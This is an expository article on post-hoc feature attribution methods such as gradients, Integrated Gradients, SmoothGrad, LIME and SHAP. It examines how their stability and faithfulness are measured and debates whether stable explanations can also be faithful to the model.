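# Stability versus faithfulness in post-hoc attribution explanations

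## How the stability and faithfulness of attributions are measured

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output of a machine learning model. For a model that assesses loan applications, the features might be income, debts and years in work. For an image classifier they are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the image. An attribution is post-hoc if it is computed after training, for a model that was not designed to explain itself. Developers use attributions to look for spurious features, and clinicians can use them to judge whether a diagnosis rests on medical evidence. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a bank's proposal to pick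 those reasons by attribution score.

People commonly want attributions to be both faithful and stable. An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computes, even when the model is wrong about the world. It is stable if it changes little when the input changes little. Researchers disagree about whether one attribution can have both properties, and much of the disagreement depends on how they measure them.

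### The attribution methods

The model $f$ turns an input $x$ with $d$ features into a number (for a classifier, the score of one class), and $\phi(x)$ is the attribution at $x$.

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, $\phi(x) = \nabla f(x)$, the vector of slopes of the output with respect to each feature. If the third entry is 2, raising the third feature by a tiny amount raises the output by about twice that amount. For an image, a picture of these slopes is called a saliency map. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how the gradient can mislead, using the single-feature model $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, but the curve flattens along the way, and the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. The gradient there makes the feature look almost irrelevant, even though it is the only one the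 model has.

Integrated Gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to $x$, then multiplying by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, and in the example the method recovers the full 0.993. However, someone has to choose the baseline, which could be a black image or the average input.

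SmoothGrad averages the input gradients at many noisy copies of the input, $\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\nabla f(x + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothing width. As Sarpong and Commey point out, this average is exactly the gradient of a different function, the model blurred with the same noise. This holds only if the gradients keep their signs, so a common variant that averages their absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

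LIME and SHAP need no gradients. LIME masks parts of the input at random, queries the model on each masked copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to $x$. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the model's output when $i$ is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time. Features not yet added still need values, which usually come from a background sample of data. The number of feature subsets doubles with every extra feature, so the general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, uses only a sample of them. TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

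### Similar inputs, different attributions

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups found that two nearly identical inputs with the same prediction can receive very different attributions. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for imperceptible changes to an image that kept the predicted label but changed the attribution as much as possible. Dombrowski and colleagues pushed the attribution towards a target image they chose while keeping the model's output nearly constant. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviews both attacks and the many formulas since proposed for measuring such changes.

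Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give perhaps the clearest example of instability. They took a photograph of a bull mastiff and found a near copy that a viewer can hardly tell from the original. ResNet, the image classifier they were explaining, gave both pictures the same label, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two saliency maps were very different.

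They found that copy by searching for it, so it shows a worst case, not how often such pairs occur. But they also added random noise to a handwritten digit, without any search. The class probability again hardly changed, while the maps from LIME and from occlusion (covering patches of the image one by one) changed drastically. So, at least for some methods, the effect can occur without an adversary.

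### Measuring faithfulness

All the usual measures of faithfulness share one idea: change the input, and compare what the model does with what the attribution implies it should do. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this into the measure that much of the later argument relies on, infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

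Here $I$ is a random perturbation subtracted from the input and drawn from the distribution $\mu$. The term $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the actual drop in output. The term $I^{\top}\phi(x)$ multiplies each feature's change by its score and sums the results to give the drop predicted from the attribution. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the two drops, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

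For example, let $f(x) = x^2$ and explain it at $x = 1$ by its gradient, which is 2. Subtracting $I = 0.5$ from the input gives a predicted drop of 1 and a real drop of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, so the squared gap is 0.0625. If $I$ is instead Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, the average squared gap is $3\tau^4$. This is 0.0003 for $\tau = 0.1$ and 3 for $\tau = 1$, although the attribution, model and input are the same. The result therefore depends on the typical size of the perturbations, called the test scale.

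The choice of perturbation distribution $\mu$ also partly determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues derived the attribution that minimises infidelity for a given $\mu$ and found that many existing methods are optimal for some choice of $\mu$. If the perturbations change one feature at a time by an amount approaching zero, the optimum is the input gradient. If the only perturbation is a fixed change from the input to a baseline, the optimal attributions are those that satisfy completeness, as Integrated Gradients does. If the perturbations follow SHAP's weighting of feature subsets, the optimum multiplied by the input is the Shapley value, and SHAP had the lowest infidelity when they ran that test.

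Yeh and colleagues tested whether attributions with low infidelity are useful to people. They used pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model to rely on the image and another to rely on the caption. They then asked 16 people to tell from an attribution which half the model had used. People were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity, but only 47%, 50% and 53% of the time with input gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which is about what guessing would give. Each percentage rests on only 32 answers. The experiment also favours the attribution that minimised infidelity, because infidelity was defined by removing the left or right half of the picture, and people had to judge which half the model had used. Still, the results show that infidelity can track what a model relies on when the perturbations match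 the question.

An alternative is faithfulness correlation. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, pick random subsets $S$ of the features, all of the same size, and reset the features in each subset to baseline values. They then compute

$$\mathrm{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x),\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \bar{x}})\Big)$$

where $x_{S \to \bar{x}}$ is the input after the reset. A value of 1 means that subsets with higher total scores cause proportionally larger drops in output. Because it is a correlation, it ignores scale: multiply every score by ten and the value stays the same, whereas infidelity would shoot up. With the subset size fixed, even adding the same constant to every score makes no difference. Faithfulness correlation is thus a test of whether the scores are right relative to one another.

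Measures of faithfulness can also contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues compare infidelity with two measures from language processing, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is how much the model's predicted probability falls when it sees only the top-scoring features, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is how much it falls when those features are removed, so a large drop is good. For every pair among the three measures, they construct a model, an input and two explanations that the measures rank in opposite order. This proves that such contradictions are possible but gives little indication of how often they occur in practice. However, Sarpong and Commey cite experiments by Tomsett and colleagues in which a method at the top of one ranking was often at the bottom of another. Any claim about whether stability reduces faithfulness therefore depends on the measure of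 faithfulness used.

### Measuring stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the attribution by the change in the input, and look for the largest ratio near $x$:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r}\frac{\|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|}{\|y - x\|}$$

This is the local Lipschitz estimate. A value of 5 means that moving the input by 0.01 can move the attribution by up to 0.05. The maximum is hard to find because many attribution methods are slow and cannot be differentiated. The paper used a search procedure with 200 evaluations per input, and only 40 for LIME and SHAP, so its figures are lower bounds on the true maximum. For categorical data, where small continuous changes mean little, it took the maximum over only the test examples inside the ball around $x$. The paper says that no value of $\hat{L}$ is ideal in itself, and uses it only to compare methods.

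Yeh and colleagues drop the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution over all inputs within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r}\|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

In practice one draws a number of random neighbours and keeps the largest change. Average sensitivity, which Bhatt and colleagues introduced, takes the mean over random neighbours in place of the maximum:

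$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{avg}}(\phi, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

A maximum can depend on a few unusual points in an otherwise smooth region, as Subhash and colleagues note, while an average can hide a single nearby input where the explanation changes sharply, which is what an attacker would look for. Choosing one measure over the other can change which method appears more stable. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) reports both measures for several gradient-based methods on VGG16, an image classifier. VarGrad, which scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies under noise, had lower average sensitivity than SmoothGrad (0.599 against 0.784) but higher max-sensitivity (0.949 against 0.913).

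Bhatt and colleagues count only neighbours for which the model gives the same output as for $x$, while the max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues has no such condition. Near a point where the model's output changes, an attribution can therefore get a poor score under Yeh and colleagues' definition simply because it reflects a real change in the model's behaviour.

The local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity are closely related. Take any neighbour $y$ within distance $r$ of $x$. The change in the attribution equals the ratio of the two changes times the distance $\|y - x\|$. The ratio is at most the Lipschitz value $L$ (the true maximum for that radius) and the distance is at most $r$, so the change is at most $L\,r$. This holds for every neighbour, including the worst one, and hence

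$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, x, r) \le L\,r$$

A small Lipschitz value guarantees a small max-sensitivity, but the converse fails for a very common kind of model, networks built from the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$. These networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each linear region and can jump at the border. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = \max(0, x)$ is 1 at $x = 0.001$ and 0 just below zero, barely more than 0.001 away, so the ratio of the change in gradient to the change in input is nearly 1,000. At $x = 0.000001$ the ratio is nearly a million, and it grows without limit as the input approaches zero. Max-sensitivity with a radius of 0.1 is 1 at both inputs. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because it is bounded whenever the attribution scores are.

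Max-sensitivity does not distinguish an attribution that jumps from one that drifts steadily by the same total amount. For a smooth model, as the radius shrinks, the Lipschitz value of the input gradient approaches the model's curvature (how fast the gradient changes as the input moves), while max-sensitivity goes to zero. Doubling the attribution scores doubles both measures, so comparisons between methods mean little until their scores are on a common scale.

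### Two extreme cases

The linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ has the input gradient $(3, 1)$ at every input. If this gradient is used as the attribution, every measure of sensitivity is zero. Subtracting a perturbation $(I_1, I_2)$ from the input lowers the output by exactly $3I_1 + I_2$, as the attribution predicts, so infidelity is also zero for any distribution of perturbations. For this model, there is no trade-off between stability and faithfulness.

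Integrated Gradients and SHAP multiply the slope by the distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero they give $(3x_1, x_2)$, so their attributions do change with the input. The change is proportional and at most three times the change in the input, so the explanation is not fragile in the usual sense. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied LIME and SHAP to a linear classifier on two-dimensional data, the attributions were fairly stable. On a small neural network, they varied a lot between neighbouring points.

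An attribution at $x$ can predict the output change perfectly for every perturbation in a neighbourhood only if the model is linear (up to a constant) in that neighbourhood, so infidelity vanishes only in the linear case. For a nonlinear model, every attribution leaves some error, and the attribution with the least error generally differs from one input to the next. Stability and faithfulness can therefore conflict only when the model is nonlinear.

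At the other extreme is an explanation that ignores the model, such as a method that returns the score 2 for every input to every model. Its sensitivity is zero at any radius. In the earlier example, $f(x) = x^2$, the gradient is $2x$, with a Lipschitz value of 2 and a max-sensitivity of $2r$, so the constant is more stable. The constant is correct at $x = 1$, but at $x = 3$ the true slope is 6, and with Gaussian perturbations of size $\tau$ the infidelity of the constant exceeds that of the gradient by $(2 - 6)^2\tau^2 = 16\tau^2$.

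Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation has the lowest possible max-sensitivity but is vacuous, so stability cannot be the goal by itself. The sensible question is how far sensitivity can fall before infidelity rises, and they argue that up to a point the two fall together.

### Other sources of variation

An attribution can also change while the input stays the same, and people often call this instability too. One cause is that LIME and KernelSHAP draw random samples, so two runs may disagree. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of a credit model that rejects an applicant with high confidence. In one SHAP run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In a second run on the same model and applicant, they were savings, checking account and credit history. The researchers used background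 samples of 100 rows, a size they describe as realistic, and cite earlier work in which larger samples reduced the problem but took more computation.

Resampling noise can affect the measures defined earlier. If LIME's scores differ between two runs on the same input, they will also differ between two neighbouring inputs. The local Lipschitz estimate divides that difference by a very small distance, which can make the estimate large. Some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in LIME could come from this noise, although for images they attribute it to LIME scoring whole patches of pixels at once.

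Attributions can also depend on the explainer's settings, such as the smoothing width and number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad, or the baseline in Integrated Gradients. Subhash and colleagues hold that an attribution should ideally not depend on these settings. Sarpong and Commey disagree about baselines. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ from the baseline $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ from the baseline $(1, 0)$. Both are right, since each decomposes the change in output from a different baseline. This seems to justify dependence on the baseline. It would not justify dependence on the number of noisy copies, which affects only how precisely SmoothGrad estimates a fixed quantity.

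Stability under retraining concerns whether attributions stay the same when the model is trained again with another random seed or on slightly different data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds. On a fixed test set, the order of importance was unstable for 23% of feature pairs. The figure rose to 37% when the test set varied too, so attributing all of that instability to retraining would have overstated its effect.

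Experiments must be designed to separate these causes. Hwang and colleagues use two random seeds, one for training and one for the explainer's background sample, and vary one while holding the other fixed. Retraining generally mattered more on their smaller datasets and the explainer more on the larger ones. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) uses SHAP for logistic regression, which involves no randomness, so any difference between two explanations must come from the models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), ten runs of TreeSHAP on one input had zero variance and repeated runs of KernelSHAP had a variance of 0.007, compared with 0.145 between different models.

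Stability under changes to the model is not always desirable either. Subhash and colleagues describe a check in which researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones. The attribution should then change a great deal, because one that stays the same cannot depend on what the model learned.

Finally, some recent work uses "stability" for a different property. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) starts from a selected set of features, such as the top-scoring pixels, and masks the rest of the input. It defines the selection as stable if adding a few more features leaves the model's prediction unchanged. "Hard" stability requires this for every addition up to a given number of features, while "soft" stability measures the share of those additions for which it holds. In one example, a vision model recognises a loggerhead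 turtle in a photograph from the pixels that LIME selected, but predicts a coral reef after three more features are added. The input and its attribution scores stay fixed throughout this test, and only the set of unmasked features changes.

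## The case for requiring stable explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured the instability of attributions because they considered it a defect. They worried that a single attribution might be too brittle to teach anyone much about a complex model, and might leave people falsely believing they understood it. They gave two reasons for wanting similar inputs to get similar explanations. First, an explanation that is valid around a point has to stay roughly the same near that point, whatever form it takes. Second, people may want to use the explanation in place of the model to predict outputs for slightly different inputs, which works only if the explanation holds throughout the neighbourhood of the original input.

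They state both reasons without proof, but for attributions read as slopes a short calculation supports them. Suppose $\phi(x)$ predicts the model's output to within $\varepsilon$ at every point $z$ within distance $r$ of $x$:

$$\big|f(z) - f(x) - \phi(x)^{\top}(z - x)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose also that $\phi(y)$ does equally well around a neighbour $y$ that is at most $r$ away. The two regions overlap, and the overlap contains a ball of radius at least $r/2$. Inside that ball both linear predictions are within $\varepsilon$ of the model, so they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. Two linear functions can stay that close across the whole ball only if their slopes are similar:

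$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \le \frac{4\varepsilon}{r}$$

Attributions that are accurate over a neighbourhood are stable. So if two neighbouring inputs get very different attributions, at least one must be badly wrong somewhere nearby.

In the model $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000\,x_2)$, the second feature adds only a tiny, rapid ripple. The input gradient is $(3, 10)$ at $x_2 = 0$ and $(3, -10)$ at $x_2 = 0.00314$. Both are correct slopes, but someone who used either to predict the effect of changing $x_2$ by 0.1 would expect the output to move by 1, when it can move by at most 0.02. The attribution $(3, 0)$ is the same everywhere, and its predictions are never off by more than 0.02. It is therefore the better explanation for approximating the model over distances like 0.1.

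The calculation does not show that stable explanations are accurate. A constant explanation that ignores the model is perfectly stable but can be arbitrarily wrong. If the model is so nonlinear that no linear summary is accurate across the neighbourhood, the calculation also gives no reason to prefer a stable summary to an unstable one.

### The 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven methods: LIME, SHAP, saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, the gradient multiplied by the input, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. For each input, they searched within a radius of 0.1 for the neighbour that gave the largest local Lipschitz estimate, using 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP and 200 for the other methods.

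They began with standard tabular datasets, training random forests (averages of many decision trees) and testing only LIME and SHAP. They then explained a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits, using 100 test images. The search took so much computation on ImageNet photographs that they ran it for only a few, one of which gave the pair of bull mastiff pictures described earlier.

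All the methods tested on digits changed considerably under the worst perturbations. Methods that work by perturbing the input were less stable than those that use gradients, and LIME was the least stable. The smaller search budget cannot explain this, since a shorter search tends to miss the worst perturbations and so makes a method look more stable than it is.

Other parts of the set-up may have made LIME and SHAP look worse. Some of the measured change could be sampling noise. The search also did not require the model's prediction to stay the same, although the paper's informal description of stability did. This matters for random forests because their output is a step function, so a tiny change in the input can change the prediction abruptly if it crosses a threshold. An explanation that changes with the prediction may accurately reflect the model.

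Later theory also complicates the ranking. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) covers methods that score features by removing them, such as LIME, SHAP and occlusion. It proves that if the model's output cannot change arbitrarily fast, the change in such an attribution is at most proportional to the change in the input. Guarantees for gradient methods also require that the gradient cannot change arbitrarily fast. A ReLU network meets the first condition but not the second, so in theory removal methods have the better guarantee. This does not contradict the experiments, because the guarantee is only an upper bound on how much attributions change, and random forests do not meet even the first condition. But it suggests that the 2018 ranking is a result about particular implementations and models. The finding that nearly identical inputs can get very different attributions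 does not depend on the ranking.

### Should the explanation include the noisy pixels?

At the end of the paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. Their example is an image classifier that relies partly on the object in the picture and partly on background noise. The object matters in the same way for every input, but the importance of particular noisy pixels varies. The question is whether the explanation should include those pixels.

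They think that whether noisy pixels belong in an explanation probably depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the model may want an exact trace from output back to input, which should include those pixels. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it was trained on needs an explanation that includes only the aspects the model uses consistently. They suggest that for this second purpose, it may be necessary to require the explanation to be even more stable than the model.

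In the ripple example, the second feature corresponds to the noisy pixels. A developer could learn from the attribution $(3, 10)$ that the model is strangely sensitive to that feature, but couldn't learn this from $(3, 0)$. A scientist who suspects that the ripple is an accident of training would prefer $(3, 0)$. So the best-known argument for stability has a fairly large exception, since debugging is one of the main uses of attributions.

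One way to avoid choosing between stability and faithfulness is to change the model. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposes networks of the form $f(x) = \theta(x)^{\top}h(x)$. Here $h(x)$ is a set of features or learned concepts, and $\theta(x)$ is a set of coefficients that a neural network computes for each input. The coefficients serve as the explanation. Training penalizes coefficients that don't match the model's actual slopes, which pushes the network to behave almost linearly around each input. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. On data about the risk of reoffending, two people who differed only in recorded race received more consistent explanations with the penalty than without it.

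This is good evidence that developers can get stability and faithfulness together if they are free to design the model for both. It does not help anyone who has to explain an existing model, and the authors accept that post-hoc explanations may be the only option in that case.

The same paper makes a stronger claim, that most attribution methods are unstable even when the model they explain is robust. Part of the evidence is another noisy digit, for which the post-hoc explanations changed considerably while the output hardly changed. But a steady output does not show that the method caused the instability, because in the ripple example the output also barely changes between $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0.00314$, even though the true slope reverses.

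### Stability as evidence of real patterns

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, turned the brief remark about understanding the phenomenon into a full argument. He thinks people disagree about stability partly because they want different things explained, and he distinguishes four:

1. how the model produces outputs in the neighbourhood of one input;
2. how the model turns inputs into outputs in general;
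3. why a given input led to a given outcome, and what change would have led to a different one;
4. how the model captures real patterns in the data, and through them in the world.

Only the fourth involves how the model relates to the world, and it is the one that he argues requires robust explanations.

Hancox-Li calls an explanation robust if several methods that are at least partly independent all generate it. He borrows the idea from the philosophy of science, where it goes back to the biologist Richard Levins. Scientists have more reason to believe a result if they can reach it by several partly independent routes, partly because the methods are less likely to all be wrong. If two fully independent methods each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 4%. Agreement also shows that the result does not depend on an assumption that only one of the methods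 makes.

He then gives three reasons to be troubled by the finding that LIME and SHAP explanations can change drastically between neighbouring inputs.

The first reason to require stable explanations is measurement error. All data have finite precision. If a lender records an applicant's income to the nearest hundred dollars, and the main reason for rejection changes within that range, the lender does not know which reason applies to the applicant's true income.

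A second reason to require stable explanations is that we normally expect a model to process similar inputs in similar ways, especially when it gives them the same output. If the explanations for two such inputs differ sharply, it is doubtful that they capture how the model works. It is also hard to check which explanation is right, because LIME and SHAP imitate only the relation between inputs and outputs, and the model's inner workings are opaque.

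The third reason is that similar phenomena usually have similar explanations, except in chaotic systems. An explanation that changes abruptly between similar cases is therefore unlikely to reflect a real pattern in the world.

Hancox-Li adds an ethical argument. People who have been refused credit tend to take an explanation as a justification, and they expect it to rest on something real, such as the tendency of people who repaid past loans to repay the next one. But many models may predict almost equally well on the same data (a group called the Rashomon set), and the explanations for the same refusal can differ between them. This creates a moral hazard, because an organisation could pick the model whose explanation looks best to customers or regulators, for example one in which race appears unimportant, and present that explanation as the only one.

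*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that where law and ethics require consistent reasoning, an explanation that varies arbitrarily across similar cases is worse than none, because it gives a false impression of transparency. This argument depends heavily on the variation being arbitrary. If the model treated two similar applicants differently, giving both the same explanation would also create a false impression.

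Hancox-Li accepts that some explanations need not be robust. If the aim is only to tell users how a model arrived at its output, the explanation may not need to reflect real patterns. For debugging, he considers an unstable explanation good enough for checking that the model's mathematics behaves as expected, but not for improving the model, because real patterns can suggest which features to build and what data to collect next.

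### Agreement between methods is a different property

Hancox-Li defines robustness as agreement between methods, but the instability he discusses is sensitivity to small changes in the input. The philosopher of science Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warned against this kind of shift between notions of robustness, since the reasons that support one do not automatically support another.

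Neither stability nor agreement between methods guarantees the other. For the function $\max(0, z)$, one could compute the slope by calculus or by changing the input very slightly and measuring the change in output. Both methods give 1 just above zero and 0 just below it, so they agree at each point, but the explanation is unstable because it changes abruptly between nearby inputs. Conversely, two methods that each return a different constant are both perfectly stable but disagree.

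Two of Hancox-Li's arguments therefore support requiring agreement, but not low sensitivity to input changes. The argument about independent errors does not apply to LIME explanations of a hundred neighbouring inputs, because any bias in LIME affects all of them. The moral hazard argument concerns agreement between models. Low sensitivity would not stop an organisation from choosing the most flattering of several linear models, each with a perfectly stable explanation.

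Measurement error is a reason to require low sensitivity, but only to changes about as large as the error. The argument also concerns the applicant's real circumstances, whereas the model used the recorded income. An explanation of how the model used that figure can be correct even if a slightly different figure would have produced a different explanation.

The argument from similar processing bears most directly on faithfulness, but it assumes that the model processes neighbouring inputs similarly. Hancox-Li supports this assumption by pointing out that ensembles of decision trees tend to be smoother than single trees, though this is a tendency of some models. Where a model processes neighbouring inputs differently, the argument gives no reason to want similar explanations for them.

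Even checking whether methods agree is less informative than it seems, because disagreement does not show that either method is wrong. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) points out that LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions, so they can be expected to differ even when both are faithful.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, treat the two properties separately and require both. Each method must first give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. Checking whether several methods agree is worthwhile only once each does this. The demand for different explanations rules out a method that explains every case the same way, which a stability requirement alone would allow. They rely on consistency mainly because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare with, so consistency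 is generally the only check available. They accept that it does not guarantee correctness. They also note that existing studies show only that inconsistency damages trust in an explanation, and that how strongly consistency correlates with correctness remains to be tested.

### Evidence about the world and evidence about the model

Stable explanations are not necessarily faithful, even if they tend to reflect patterns in the world, because faithfulness concerns the model, and the model may have learned something other than those patterns.

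Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency methods highlighted, among other regions, the markers that technicians place on an image to show left and right. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of equal size, which showed that the networks were using the markers. The markers have nothing to do with the disease and were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. A faithful explanation has to include the markers, whereas one selected for reflecting real patterns in the disease would leave them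 out and hide a flaw that a hospital needs to know about.

Stability does not reliably identify real patterns either. A network that relied on the marker in the same way for every image could have very stable attributions. Oh and Jin describe a harder case, in which a model relies on the patient's position, which correlates with the diagnosis in every population that anyone can test. The model would pass all of these tests, and its explanation could be faithful and stable, even though the position is not a sign of disease. Researchers would need knowledge from outside the model to discover this, or an intervention such as imaging every patient in the same position.

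Philosophers also dispute whether agreement between derivations confirms anything about the world. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, argues that it can, with qualifications. If modellers derive a result again without an assumption they had thought necessary, they have more reason to think that the remaining core of the model produces it. Empirical confirmation also requires links between the model's components and observed evidence. Hancox-Li anticipated a worry of this kind and replied that machine learning models, unlike many theoretical ones, are built from empirical data. That is a partial answer at best, because models trained on the same data learn the same accidental patterns, and ten networks trained on the X-rays above might well agree about the markers.

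Hancox-Li's argument gives scientists a reason to treat unstable attributions as poor hypotheses about the world, but it is much weaker as an argument about what a particular model computes.

### From robust explanations to faithful ones

In the position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should evaluate models by examining their internal mechanisms as well as their outputs. They say this requires claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Without robustness, they argue, several conflicting interpretations can fit the same behaviour. A robust interpretation should therefore help uncover the faithful one, and different robust interpretations should share some findings.

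For the effectiveness of robustness they cite a single study, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*. Yin and colleagues replaced words in a text with synonyms, kept only versions for which the model's score hardly changed, and searched for the version that most altered the ranking of the words by importance. Their stability score is the correlation between the old and new rankings. They compared it with comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's score when the top words are removed, and with the smallest adversarial change to the top words' numerical representations that flips the prediction. These are some of their results for the language model BERT on film reviews:

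| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Change needed to flip (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| Input gradient | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.853 |
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 |

The paper introduces VaPGD, which changes the word representations in several small steps to lower the model's confidence, then scores each word by how far its representation moved.

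If comprehensiveness is the test of faithfulness, the results count against Lee and colleagues. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness but was much less stable than the gradient methods. The contrast was greater on restaurant and business reviews, where LIME again had the highest comprehensiveness (0.511) but a stability of 0.002, while VaPGD had a comprehensiveness of 0.285 and a stability of 0.832.

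Stable methods did better on the flipping test, where the two most stable ones scored highest. VaPGD had an advantage because it uses the same attack algorithm as the test, but the ordinary input gradient did nearly as well without that advantage. This gives some support to the idea that stable explanations are faithful about small changes to the input.

Yin and colleagues' work does not strongly support the general claim that stable explanations are faithful. They treat stability as one of the criteria of faithfulness, so a high stability score is not independent evidence for that claim. They call methods such as VaPGD "robustness-based" because the methods borrow techniques from research on adversarial attacks. They also acknowledge that further analysis is needed to tell whether a low stability score comes from the model or from the explanation method.

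Lee and colleagues give an example in which robustness is not enough. A model translating "the doctor" into Spanish must use the masculine or feminine form, and one of its neurons determines whether it uses the masculine. In a simplified training set, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One could interpret the neuron as detecting doctors, which would suggest bias, or as detecting men, which would not. Lee and colleagues concede that both interpretations are reproducible. The two can be distinguished only by their predictions for cases outside the training data, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

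## The case that a fragile model should get a fragile explanation

Several arguments for stability assume that a model processes similar inputs in similar ways, but some models don't. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, describe a decision tree that first checks whether the second feature is below 3. Two inputs differ only in that feature, which is 2.99 for one and 3.01 for the other. The tree sends them down different branches, where it probably uses different features. If it does, a correct explanation has to give different reasons for the two outputs, however close the inputs are.

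Zhou and colleagues don't specify the branches, but suppose a lender's tree first checks how long an applicant has been in their job. Below 3 years, it approves anyone with savings above \$10,000. At 3 years or more, it ignores savings and approves anyone with an income above \$40,000. The tree would approve two applicants who both have \$15,000 in savings and an income of \$50,000, one with 2.99 years in the job and the other with 3.01.

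We score each feature by setting it to zero and recording whether the applicant loses the approval. For the first applicant, savings score 1 and everything else scores 0. For the second, income scores 1 and everything else scores 0. The inputs are 0.02 apart and the attributions are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, so the local Lipschitz estimate is at least about 71. Giving savings and income 0.5 each for both applicants would be perfectly stable, but it would be wrong for both, because the first would still be approved with no income and the second with no savings.

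Counting only neighbours with the same output, as Bhatt and colleagues do, would not help here. The outputs are identical, so the correct explanation would still get a very poor stability score.

The example shows only that correct explanations can be unstable. If both branches tested income, the same explanation could be correct for both applicants. Stability also depends on the attribution method. A tree's output is a step function, so its input gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient-based explanation would be perfectly stable but useless.

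Subhash and colleagues argue that if a model's output changes quickly with its input, a faithful explanation may need to change quickly too. They credit Yeh and colleagues with the first theoretical study of how a model's sensitivity relates to that of its explanation. One objection to lowering an explanation's sensitivity, as Yeh and colleagues aim to do, is that the explanation may be sensitive because the model is.

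Subhash and colleagues also point out that a fixed cap on the local Lipschitz value applies to every small change in the input, including those that change the prediction, when people most need the explanation to change. They therefore recommend making explanations as stable as possible subject to a constraint on faithfulness.

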